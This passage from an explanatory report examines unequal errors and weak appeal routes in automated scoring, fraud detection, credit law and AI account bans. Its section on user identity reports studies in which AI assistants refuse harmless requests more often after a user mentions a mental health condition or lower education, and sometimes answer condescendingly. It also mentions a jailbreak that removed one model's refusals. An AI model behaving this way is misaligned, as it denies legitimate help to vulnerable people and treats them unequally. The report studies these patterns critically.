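The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known case of unequal fraud scoring. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The model also learned from earlier cases, so past suspicion could influence later scores. Staff checked high-scoring applications by hand but weren't told why the scores were high.

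The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The model was one of several causes. Staff also chose whole groups of parents to investigate, and under a strict reading of the law, a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake, which made a biased score much more damaging.

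Amsterdam tried hard to avoid repeating this when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the model used 15 characteristics, left out nationality and gender, and learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers reweighted the training data, and in further tests the gap largely disappeared.

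The city then tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam dropped the project. The trial was small, so some of the reversal may have been chance, but it shows that a correction can work on old data and fail on new applicants. Running a limited trial first let the city find the problem before it used the model on everyone.

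The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns from 2014. The IRS had audited about 780,000 of those returns. The researchers concluded that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

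Elzayn and colleagues used random audits that the IRS carries out for research to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Picking the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Some policies that focused on wrongly claimed credits would have, as would some that tried to avoid audits that found nothing. So the disparity depended heavily on what the IRS chose to look for.

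AI companies have a similar choice between counting policy violations and weighing each one by the harm it could do. If one group commits many trivial violations and another commits a few serious ones, counting will mostly restrict the first group and weighing will mostly restrict the second.

### When users say who they are

A language model can also treat groups differently without any risk score, just because the user mentions something personal. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found early signs of this in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They gave GPT-3.5 short user biographies, and it refused requests for forbidden information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of some other teams, so the way a model responds to identity can be quite arbitrary.

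In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models ordinary factual and science questions, along with biographies of invented users who differed in education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, but 3.6% when it was given no biography. When it refused less educated users, its wording was condescending, mocking or patronising 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

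A larger study suggests that such effects have become weaker. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues tested 15 personas on 16 models, using three tasks and nine wordings of each prompt. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but the choice of model and task had a larger effect. More capable models were also less sensitive to the persona. The researchers concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas. But their tasks were text classification, such as judging whether a sentence is offensive, and most people use assistants for other things.

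The most detailed recent evidence is about mental health. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave eight models 176 tasks that required several steps and the use of tools such as search. Each task came in a harmless version, a harmful version, and a harmful version with a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to stop the model from refusing. The user's message began in one of three ways:

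1. It went straight to the task.
2. It opened with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel.
3. It opened with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

GPT-4o graded how fully the model had carried out each task, and a separate check counted a refusal at any point, even after several completed steps. Refusal rates for the harmless and harmful versions were:

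| Model | Harmless: no biography | Harmless: biography | Harmless: with disclosure | Harmful: no biography | Harmful: with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% | 48.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT 5-mini | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 44.3% | 47.2% |
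| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 35.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 47.7% | 61.9% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the biography and disclosure together added 18 percentage points to refusals of harmless tasks and about one point to refusals of harmful ones. DeepSeek did much better, refusing 14 points more of the harmful tasks and no more of the harmless ones. But with the jailbreak, DeepSeek refused nothing, whatever the user had disclosed.

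More than half of the increase for Opus came from the biography, which contained nothing about health. The disclosure added only eight points, raising the number of refused tasks from 67 to 81. The p-value for this step, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if disclosure had no effect, was 0.013. That would be fairly good evidence from a single test, but Yildirim tested eight models, and running more tests makes a small p-value more likely to appear by luck. The study corrects for this by multiplying the smallest of the eight p-values by eight, which gives about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for the full 18-point increase stays well below that limit after the correction.

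The p-value also implies that, after the disclosure, Opus refused 21 harmless tasks it had previously accepted and accepted seven it had previously refused. There is no obvious reason why disclosing a mental health condition would make those seven tasks more acceptable, so some of the changes were probably random variation between runs. With twice as many tasks and the same pattern, 42 against 14, the result would have remained significant after the correction.

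Yildirim also checked whether other health disclosures had the same effect, by replacing the last sentence with one about a chronic health condition or a physical disability. This check included only DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show whether Opus reacts specifically to mental health. On harmless tasks, neither replacement reliably changed how well the models did, whereas the mental health sentence lowered DeepSeek's score by 3.6 points and Sonnet's by 5.0. The same two drops were not statistically significant in the main analysis, but they are here because the correction covers three models instead of eight. On harmful tasks, the disability sentence lowered DeepSeek's score by 4.6 points, and the mental health sentence had no reliable effect.

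Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma explains the results. A model might treat the disclosure as a sign that the user is vulnerable, a safety filter might react to certain words, or the extra text might distract the model. The harmless tasks are also counterparts of harmful ones, so a model is more likely to refuse them than a request for a recipe. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently. Still, personal details can probably make some models less useful to people who mean no harm. This matters for any assistant with a memory, because a user who mentions a diagnosis once could get more refusals for months without knowing why.

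### Testing for unequal errors

The most direct safeguard is to measure errors separately for each group. This is harder for American lenders because Regulation B, the federal regulation on credit discrimination, generally bars them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. They therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, much as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxpayers. They also have to allow for selective labels, since they can't count the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

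A lender that finds a disparity can look for a less discriminatory model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that there are usually many models with about the same accuracy, which can affect groups quite differently. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and 5.0% of the loans go bad. The lender trains 200 variants, dropping some characteristics and changing the weight of others. One variant approves 59% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants, and 5.1% of its loans go bad. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate has risen from 0.70 to 0.83, while the share of loans that go bad has risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

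These numbers are invented, and a real search may not find such a favorable trade-off. Some of the best variant's apparent fairness may also be due to chance, since it was picked from 200, so the lender should test it again on applicants whose data wasn't used in the search. Given Amsterdam's experience, the lender should probably also run a small live trial.

AI companies mostly don't know their users' race or health, and collecting psychiatric diagnoses just to check for fairness would be a bad idea. Matched-user tests don't need this data. The company sends its assistant the same request from invented users who differ in one respect, as Yildirim did, and compares the answers. To separate a real effect from random variation, it should send each request several times and use several wordings of the disclosure. It should test the disclosure both in the message and in the assistant's memory,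 because the two may have different effects.

The tests need both harmless and harmful requests, because if a company looked only at harmful ones, the extra refusals would look like a safety improvement. A company could also test for the kind of bias Sap and colleagues found by rewriting the same request in different dialects or in the English of a second-language speaker.

A matched test can miss errors that arise when two groups use an assistant differently. If night-shift workers are active at the hours when teenagers usually are, OpenAI's age prediction could wrongly put more of them in the teen version. A test that changed only a user's stated job would not detect this. To detect it, the company would need error rates for real night-shift workers, perhaps from volunteers who agreed to share their job and prove their age.

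### The federal effects test

Until July 2026, American lenders had a strong legal reason to look for less discriminatory models. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. Under this test, a practice that hit a protected group disproportionately hard could be illegal even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless it could reasonably meet that need just as well in a less harmful way. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the test's wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

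The test never required equal approval rates or equal false positive rates. A lender whose model produced unequal errors only because default rates differed could argue that it needed to predict default. The lender in the example above would have had a weaker argument if it had found the fairer variant and kept using the original.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the test, effective July 21. Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) now states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The regulation still forbids intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking fact as a proxy for race. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit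 programmes.

According to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Proposes Amendments to Regs Implementing Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the CFPB mainly argues that the act lacks the language about effects that such liability would need, and that the legislative history can't make up for this. CEI (2018), a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, made a similar argument eight years earlier. The CFPB also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to avoid lawsuits by taking race into account, which the act was meant to prevent.

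Opponents reply that Congress modelled the act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact claims. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and NCLC says the Court treated that wording favourably in a 1971 employment case. Federal agencies jointly endorsed the effects test for credit in 1994, and the Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organisation, says several district courts have allowed such claims under the credit act. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

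The worry about pressure on lenders is reasonable if a lender responds by adjusting approvals until the numbers match. It is weaker if the lender only compares finished models. In the example, the lender used race to choose between two scorecards, but neither scorecard used race to score applicants. Critics can still object that race influenced the choice, but that seems a small drawback when the chosen scorecard approves more Black applicants with almost no extra defaults. Whether the law allows or requires choosing a scorecard this way is a separate question.

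People applying for home loans have more protection than those applying for other credit. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other housing loans, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card has to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That argument has some chance because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Federal agencies are unlikely to help. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

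Some states are moving the other way. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws against credit discrimination. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

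New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says that under the rule, a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large. It also says the lender must prove that no less discriminatory method existed. If that is accurate, a lender would have to show that it had searched thoroughly, which is hard when there are endless possible models. As of early September, no judge had ruled.

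The federal rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help companies test their models for discrimination, so they stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that the last briefs are due on January 12, 2027. The blog expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

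Whoever wins, the credit act covers only lending, so it does not protect someone whom an assistant refuses more often because of a disability or a dialect. New Jersey's rule also applies to public accommodations, meaning businesses and services open to the public, but it is unclear whether a chatbot would count as one.

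## Explanation, correction and appeal

American lenders no longer face the federal effects test, but they still have to tell applicants why they were refused. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes in the April 2026 rule, and none concerns this duty. A refused applicant can often spot a mistake that the lender can't, such as a late payment that belongs to someone with the same name. But this only helps if the applicant knows what counted against them and someone corrects the mistake.

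### From a score to a reason

Once an application is complete, a lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B. A lender that denies credit or worsens the terms must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the main reasons or explains that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't give failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

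Lenders usually choose their reasons from a list of standard phrases called reason codes. A lender with a scorecard can compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. The CFPB accepts either method. The table shows both for the applicant from the toy scorecard, who scored 620 when the cut-off was 653. The averages are invented.

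| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Difference | Average for all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +30 | +24 | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Share of credit limit in use | −30 | +8 | −38 | 0 | −30 |
| Age of oldest account | 0 | +4 | −4 | −3 | +3 |

Both methods rank the nearly full card as the top reason. Only the first method also includes the age of the oldest account, so two lenders with identical scorecards could send this applicant different notices.

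The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Its notice might list only "share of credit limit in use". If the applicant then pays the card down to 80% of its limit, the score rises to 650 and the lender refuses again. Paying it down below half would have raised the score to 665, enough for approval, but the lender had no duty to tell the applicant that.

Machine-learning scores are harder to explain because the models don't assign separate points to each fact. A common solution is to calculate Shapley values, which average a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for a typical applicant, 16% if their credit card is near its limit, 14% if they have made late payments, and 30% if both are true. The card balance adds 6 percentage points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second,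 so its Shapley value is 11. Late payments account for the other 9 points of the increase from 10% to 30%. But if an applicant with both problems paid down the card, their predicted risk would fall by 16 points, not 11, so even a correct explanation of a score can be a poor guide to changing it.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit report must also disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The lender must still give its own reasons, since it might refuse someone with an excellent credit score because their income is too low. It must also tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate in it, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told the Senate Commerce Committee.

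### Disputing a credit file

A consumer who finds an error can dispute it with the credit agency for free. The agency has five business days to pass the dispute to whoever supplied the information, and generally 30 days to finish its investigation. It can take another 15 days if the consumer sends more evidence during that time. If the supplier can't verify the information, the agency must correct or delete it. A consumer who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file.

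This burden of proof is sensible because a bank that reported a missed payment should have a record of it, while a consumer often struggles to prove that they never missed one. However, winning the dispute doesn't reverse the original refusal. The consumer has to apply again, perhaps after the house or car they wanted has been sold.

The best evidence on how many credit files contain errors comes from a study the FTC published in 2012. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three national agencies with the help of a study associate. When participants identified possible errors, the FTC had FICO rescore the reports and, after the disputes were over, compared the originals with new reports.

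About 26% of participants disputed something that might affect their score, and one in five got a correction. According to insideARM, half of those who filed disputes, or about 13% of all participants, saw their score change. Five percent of participants had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

These numbers measure accuracy imperfectly. Some corrections may have removed true information that a bank failed to verify in time, and some participants probably gave up on disputes they should have won. In a follow-up study, the FTC found that most of those with unresolved disputes still believed at least one disputed item was wrong. But the original study has a great advantage over complaint figures, because the FTC helped people look for errors whether or not a lender had refused them credit.

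Later complaint data suggest that errors remain hard to correct. The CFPB reported that in 2021 the three agencies gave relief in response to less than 2% of the complaints it examined, down from nearly 25% in 2019. In 2024, credit reporting accounted for about 85% of the more than three million complaints the CFPB received. Some of these complaints are duplicates or come from companies that dispute accurate debts for a fee, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. But in January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for failures that included ignoring evidence consumers had sent.

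### The European rulings on credit scores

European law gives people a more general right to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

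SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that the EU's rules on automated decisions didn't apply to its scores because it only calculated them, and the banks decided whom to refuse. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain much, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused anybody.

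In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm wouldn't be enough, since she probably couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

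For the applicant with the nearly full card, that explanation would be "if you had been using less than half of your credit limit, we would have approved you". This is much more useful than an American reason code.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't withhold information just by calling it a secret. The company must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see.

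### When a bank keeps its reasons to itself

Fraud controls usually come with less explanation. Under Regulation B, declining a card payment at the checkout generally isn't an adverse action, so the bank doesn't have to send the customer a notice. The lack of notice does little harm when the customer can answer a text message and try again a minute later.

Money-laundering controls make it much harder for an innocent customer to correct a mistake. Banks must report suspicious activity to the authorities, and American law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. In Britain, "tipping off" a customer can be a crime. There is good reason for the secrecy, since a money launderer who learned of an investigation could move the money. But if a bank closes the account of someone who sold a car for cash, that person may never learn which payment looked suspicious and so can't show the bank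 a receipt.

Britain has narrowed this secrecy somewhat. For contracts made since April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets suggests another compromise: an independent reviewer could see the evidence that the bank can't show the customer. The customer still wouldn't know what to rebut, but the reviewer might notice that the bank had mistaken the customer for someone else.

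### Making people prove the computer wrong

Michigan and Australia both built systems to accuse people of taking too much in benefits and left them to prove otherwise. Michigan introduced MiDAS, its automated system for unemployment insurance, in October 2013. MiDAS checked claims for mismatches with employers' records. It sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February could appear to have worked while claiming.

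The state sent these people a questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer. Many went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. If a person didn't answer, the system could record a finding of fraud with no human involved. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

State officials later reviewed the fraud findings from roughly the first two years. Of 40,195 findings the computer made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong. Together, that makes about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Human review can't be assumed to explain the whole difference in error rates, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, the process was a weak safeguard, since 44% of its fraud findings were wrong.

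Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with annual tax records. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 every fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

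The agency asked people to explain such gaps, often with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, it treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. According to a later court settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. Some of them may have owed something, but averaging couldn't show how much. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

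Under American credit law, a credit reporting agency must delete a disputed debt from a person's file if nobody can verify it. In Michigan and Australia, missing evidence counted against the person, even though the state had made the accusation and could get the records more easily. Better appeals would have helped, but many victims didn't answer even the first letter. The states could have avoided most of the harm by asking employers for weekly pay records before accusing anyone.

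### How many bans are mistakes?

A user whose account Anthropic has banned can log in and fill out an appeal form. Anthropic lists repeated policy violations, breaches of its terms and account creation from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. Banned users can still delete their account and, with some restrictions, export their data. Anthropic also publishes figures every six months:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Share of bans reversed |
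|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Around 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but each appeal was three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. Its reviewers may also have become more generous, or more users may have had evidence that was easy to check, such as proof of where they live. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason, so we can't tell why appeals succeeded more often.

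The older figures may also cover different things. Anthropic's reports on late 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for enforcement. Its report on late 2025 added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. That change came before the jump in 2026, so it can't explain the jump by itself.

Neither percentage is an error rate. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and the 0.37% counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. This is another case of selective labels. Two very different error rates could produce exactly the same published figures:

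| | If 0.5% of bans were wrong | If 10% of bans were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 57,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 45,600 (80% of them) | 84,000 (7.4% of them) |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 (92% of those) | 42,000 (50% of those) |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 352,400 (3.1% of them) | 314,000 (3.1% of them) |
| Total appeals | 398,000 | 398,000 |

If every reversal was right, the error rate is at least about 0.37% (the figure is approximate because some of the appeals concern bans from the previous period). The true rate is probably higher, because many people will move to another assistant or open a new account instead of appealing. On the other hand, the total may include millions of accounts that spammers created automatically. If 10 million of the bans were for such accounts, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million.

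Anthropic could estimate what share of its bans are mistaken by looking for errors without waiting for complaints, as the FTC did with credit reports. If staff reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen bans without knowing the original reasons and found 50 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The staff would miss some mistakes that only the user could explain, so it would help to contact the banned users too.

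Reviewing every appeal properly is also affordable. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, which is roughly six months' work for 70 full-time reviewers. Anthropic says that its safeguards team can investigate an appeal, but it doesn't say how many appeals are read by a person.

An automated appeal may repeat the first mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and allowed no further review. Meta had announced in March that AI would handle more of its appeals, and says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. Even if that is true, a lower error rate doesn't show that the AI would catch its own mistakes on appeal.

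### OpenAI's conflicting terms

OpenAI lets users contest warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, normally through a link in the email announcing the decision. People who can't get to that email can use a form on OpenAI's help page. According to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page, the company aims to review appeals and complaints in Britain within ten business days, and follows up only if it needs more information or has something to add.

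However, users can get little explanation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify" users with details and reasons, which leaves it free not to. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes appealing a warning and explaining the project, but the response didn't identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. American law requires lenders to give more information than this.

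Technical faults can lead to account suspensions regardless of how the user behaved. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI found that a technical problem had wrongly suspended some accounts, and it restored access the same day, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asks why people's appeals were failing without explanation despite reports of a bug. A reply confirms that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. If any of the failed appeals came from those accounts, a reviewer upheld a deactivation caused by a software error.

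OpenAI's terms for developers are inconsistent about whether a restriction can be undone. If OpenAI blocks an app user's safety identifier over biology or chemistry, it currently can't unblock it. A cybersecurity suspension, however, follows human review and warnings and normally ends after seven days. Anyone who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask OpenAI support to end it sooner.

The higher stakes in biology might justify a longer block, but not one that can't be corrected. A developer could restore access to a biology student whom OpenAI wrongly blocked by issuing a new identifier. But OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a developer who follows the instructions can't help. The student may not know that OpenAI made the decision, because OpenAI sends its notices to the developer. The German borrower was in a similar position before the SCHUFA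 ruling, dealing with one company that made the decision and another that couldn't explain it.

### Proving your age or identity

OpenAI handles mistaken age predictions more openly. Besides the email and the selfie or ID check described earlier, it offers an account setting that shows whether ChatGPT treats the user as over or under 18. Users who submit an ID can cover its number.

But not everyone can use this remedy. OpenAI promises that adults it has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, while other users have to check whether their account is eligible. A temporary bug has also caused the mobile app to offer verification to people who can't use it. In most countries, people without a camera can submit an ID alone, but in Italy OpenAI may ask for the camera check as well. According to an earlier OpenAI page, Italian users who didn't complete the process within 60 days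 lost access until they did.

Other people don't want to hand over a photo of their face. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one user who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie. OpenAI never receives the image and its contractor soon deletes it, so the privacy risk is probably modest. Still, the user has to give up personal data to fix the company's mistake. This is much milder than Robodebt, because a user who refuses isn't accused of anything and can keep using the teen version, but in both cases the burden of proof shifted to the person being assessed.

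Anthropic has also started to use identity checks in appeals. Since July 2026, it may ask for an ID and a selfie from a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A company spokesperson said the company aimed to let these users appeal rather than suspend them outright.

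A passport can help someone recover an account from an impostor, but it can't show why they asked about malware. It may also give the company a new reason to suspect them. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the cause. If it was, the company would have mistaken nationality for residence, and users could correct that with a utility bill if Anthropic told them what was wrong.

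### Restrictions that nobody announces

People who lose an account at least know that something has happened. When a company makes a filter more sensitive for one user, that user may notice only that the assistant refuses more often. They could easily conclude that the company has changed its rules for everyone or that they worded their question badly.

Anthropic's instructions explain how to contest a ban, a warning or a hold on an organisation, but not how to contest the company's enhanced safety filters. Users can email to dispute a warning, which might help if one came before the filters. OpenAI's appeals page covers warnings, suspensions and closures, but doesn't mention the stricter refusals that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

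Telling people that they are restricted could greatly reduce the time they spend restricted. The hypothetical student from the section on feedback loops spent 47% of weeks in strict mode. Suppose the assistant told the student about the restriction, the student asked for a review every strict week, and reviewers lifted the restriction within the week half the time. The chance of leaving strict mode after each strict week would rise from 9% to 55%, and the student would spend about 13% of weeks in strict mode.

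OpenAI's age setting shows how such a notice might look. The assistant could display "stricter cybersecurity filters are on until 12 March" with a button to request a review. The notice wouldn't have to reveal the threshold or the messages that set off the filter, and an attacker with two accounts can detect the restriction anyway by asking the same question from both. The next section discusses the objection that such notices would help attackers.

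Safety summaries are harder to contest, because an error in one may affect a conversation weeks later. Users appear to have no published way to read or correct them. A person who told ChatGPT about a character's plan to kill someone can't check whether the word "character" is in the note. Reading a note about one's own suicidal thoughts could be distressing, so a company might reasonably put it behind a warning. There seems to be less reason to stop someone from adding "this was about my novel", much as a consumer can add a statement to a credit file.

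### European rights against an AI company

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a clear and specific reason when they suspend an account for breaking their terms. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must offer a free internal appeal and can't decide it solely by automated means. Users can then take the dispute to an outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

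It isn't clear how much of this applies to a private conversation with an assistant. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ordinary ChatGPT interface among the services it reports on, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that the act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others. Unlike a refused question in a private chat, a chatbot that someone publishes in OpenAI's GPT store looks like content on a platform.

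The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that Claude was well below the threshold.

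By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including to users' fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the status of the chat function remains unsettled, though they think the risk assessment could cover it. They also expect outside researchers to gain access to more data. That data might eventually show how often OpenAI restricts the wrong people, but the designation itself doesn't give those people a new right of appeal.

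The GDPR is probably more useful to an individual. It covers personal data whether or not a service counts as a platform, and personal data should include a predicted age, a risk score or a note about someone's mental health. People can ask for a copy of their data, demand that inaccurate facts be corrected and, in many cases, object to the processing. OpenAI gives an email address for objections to age prediction.

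The right to contest an automated decision is less certain, because it applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. A permanent ban might qualify if the user needs the assistant for work. One refused question almost certainly wouldn't, and months of stricter filters fall in between. The SCHUFA ruling would make it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each ban, if that employee nearly always followed the risk score.

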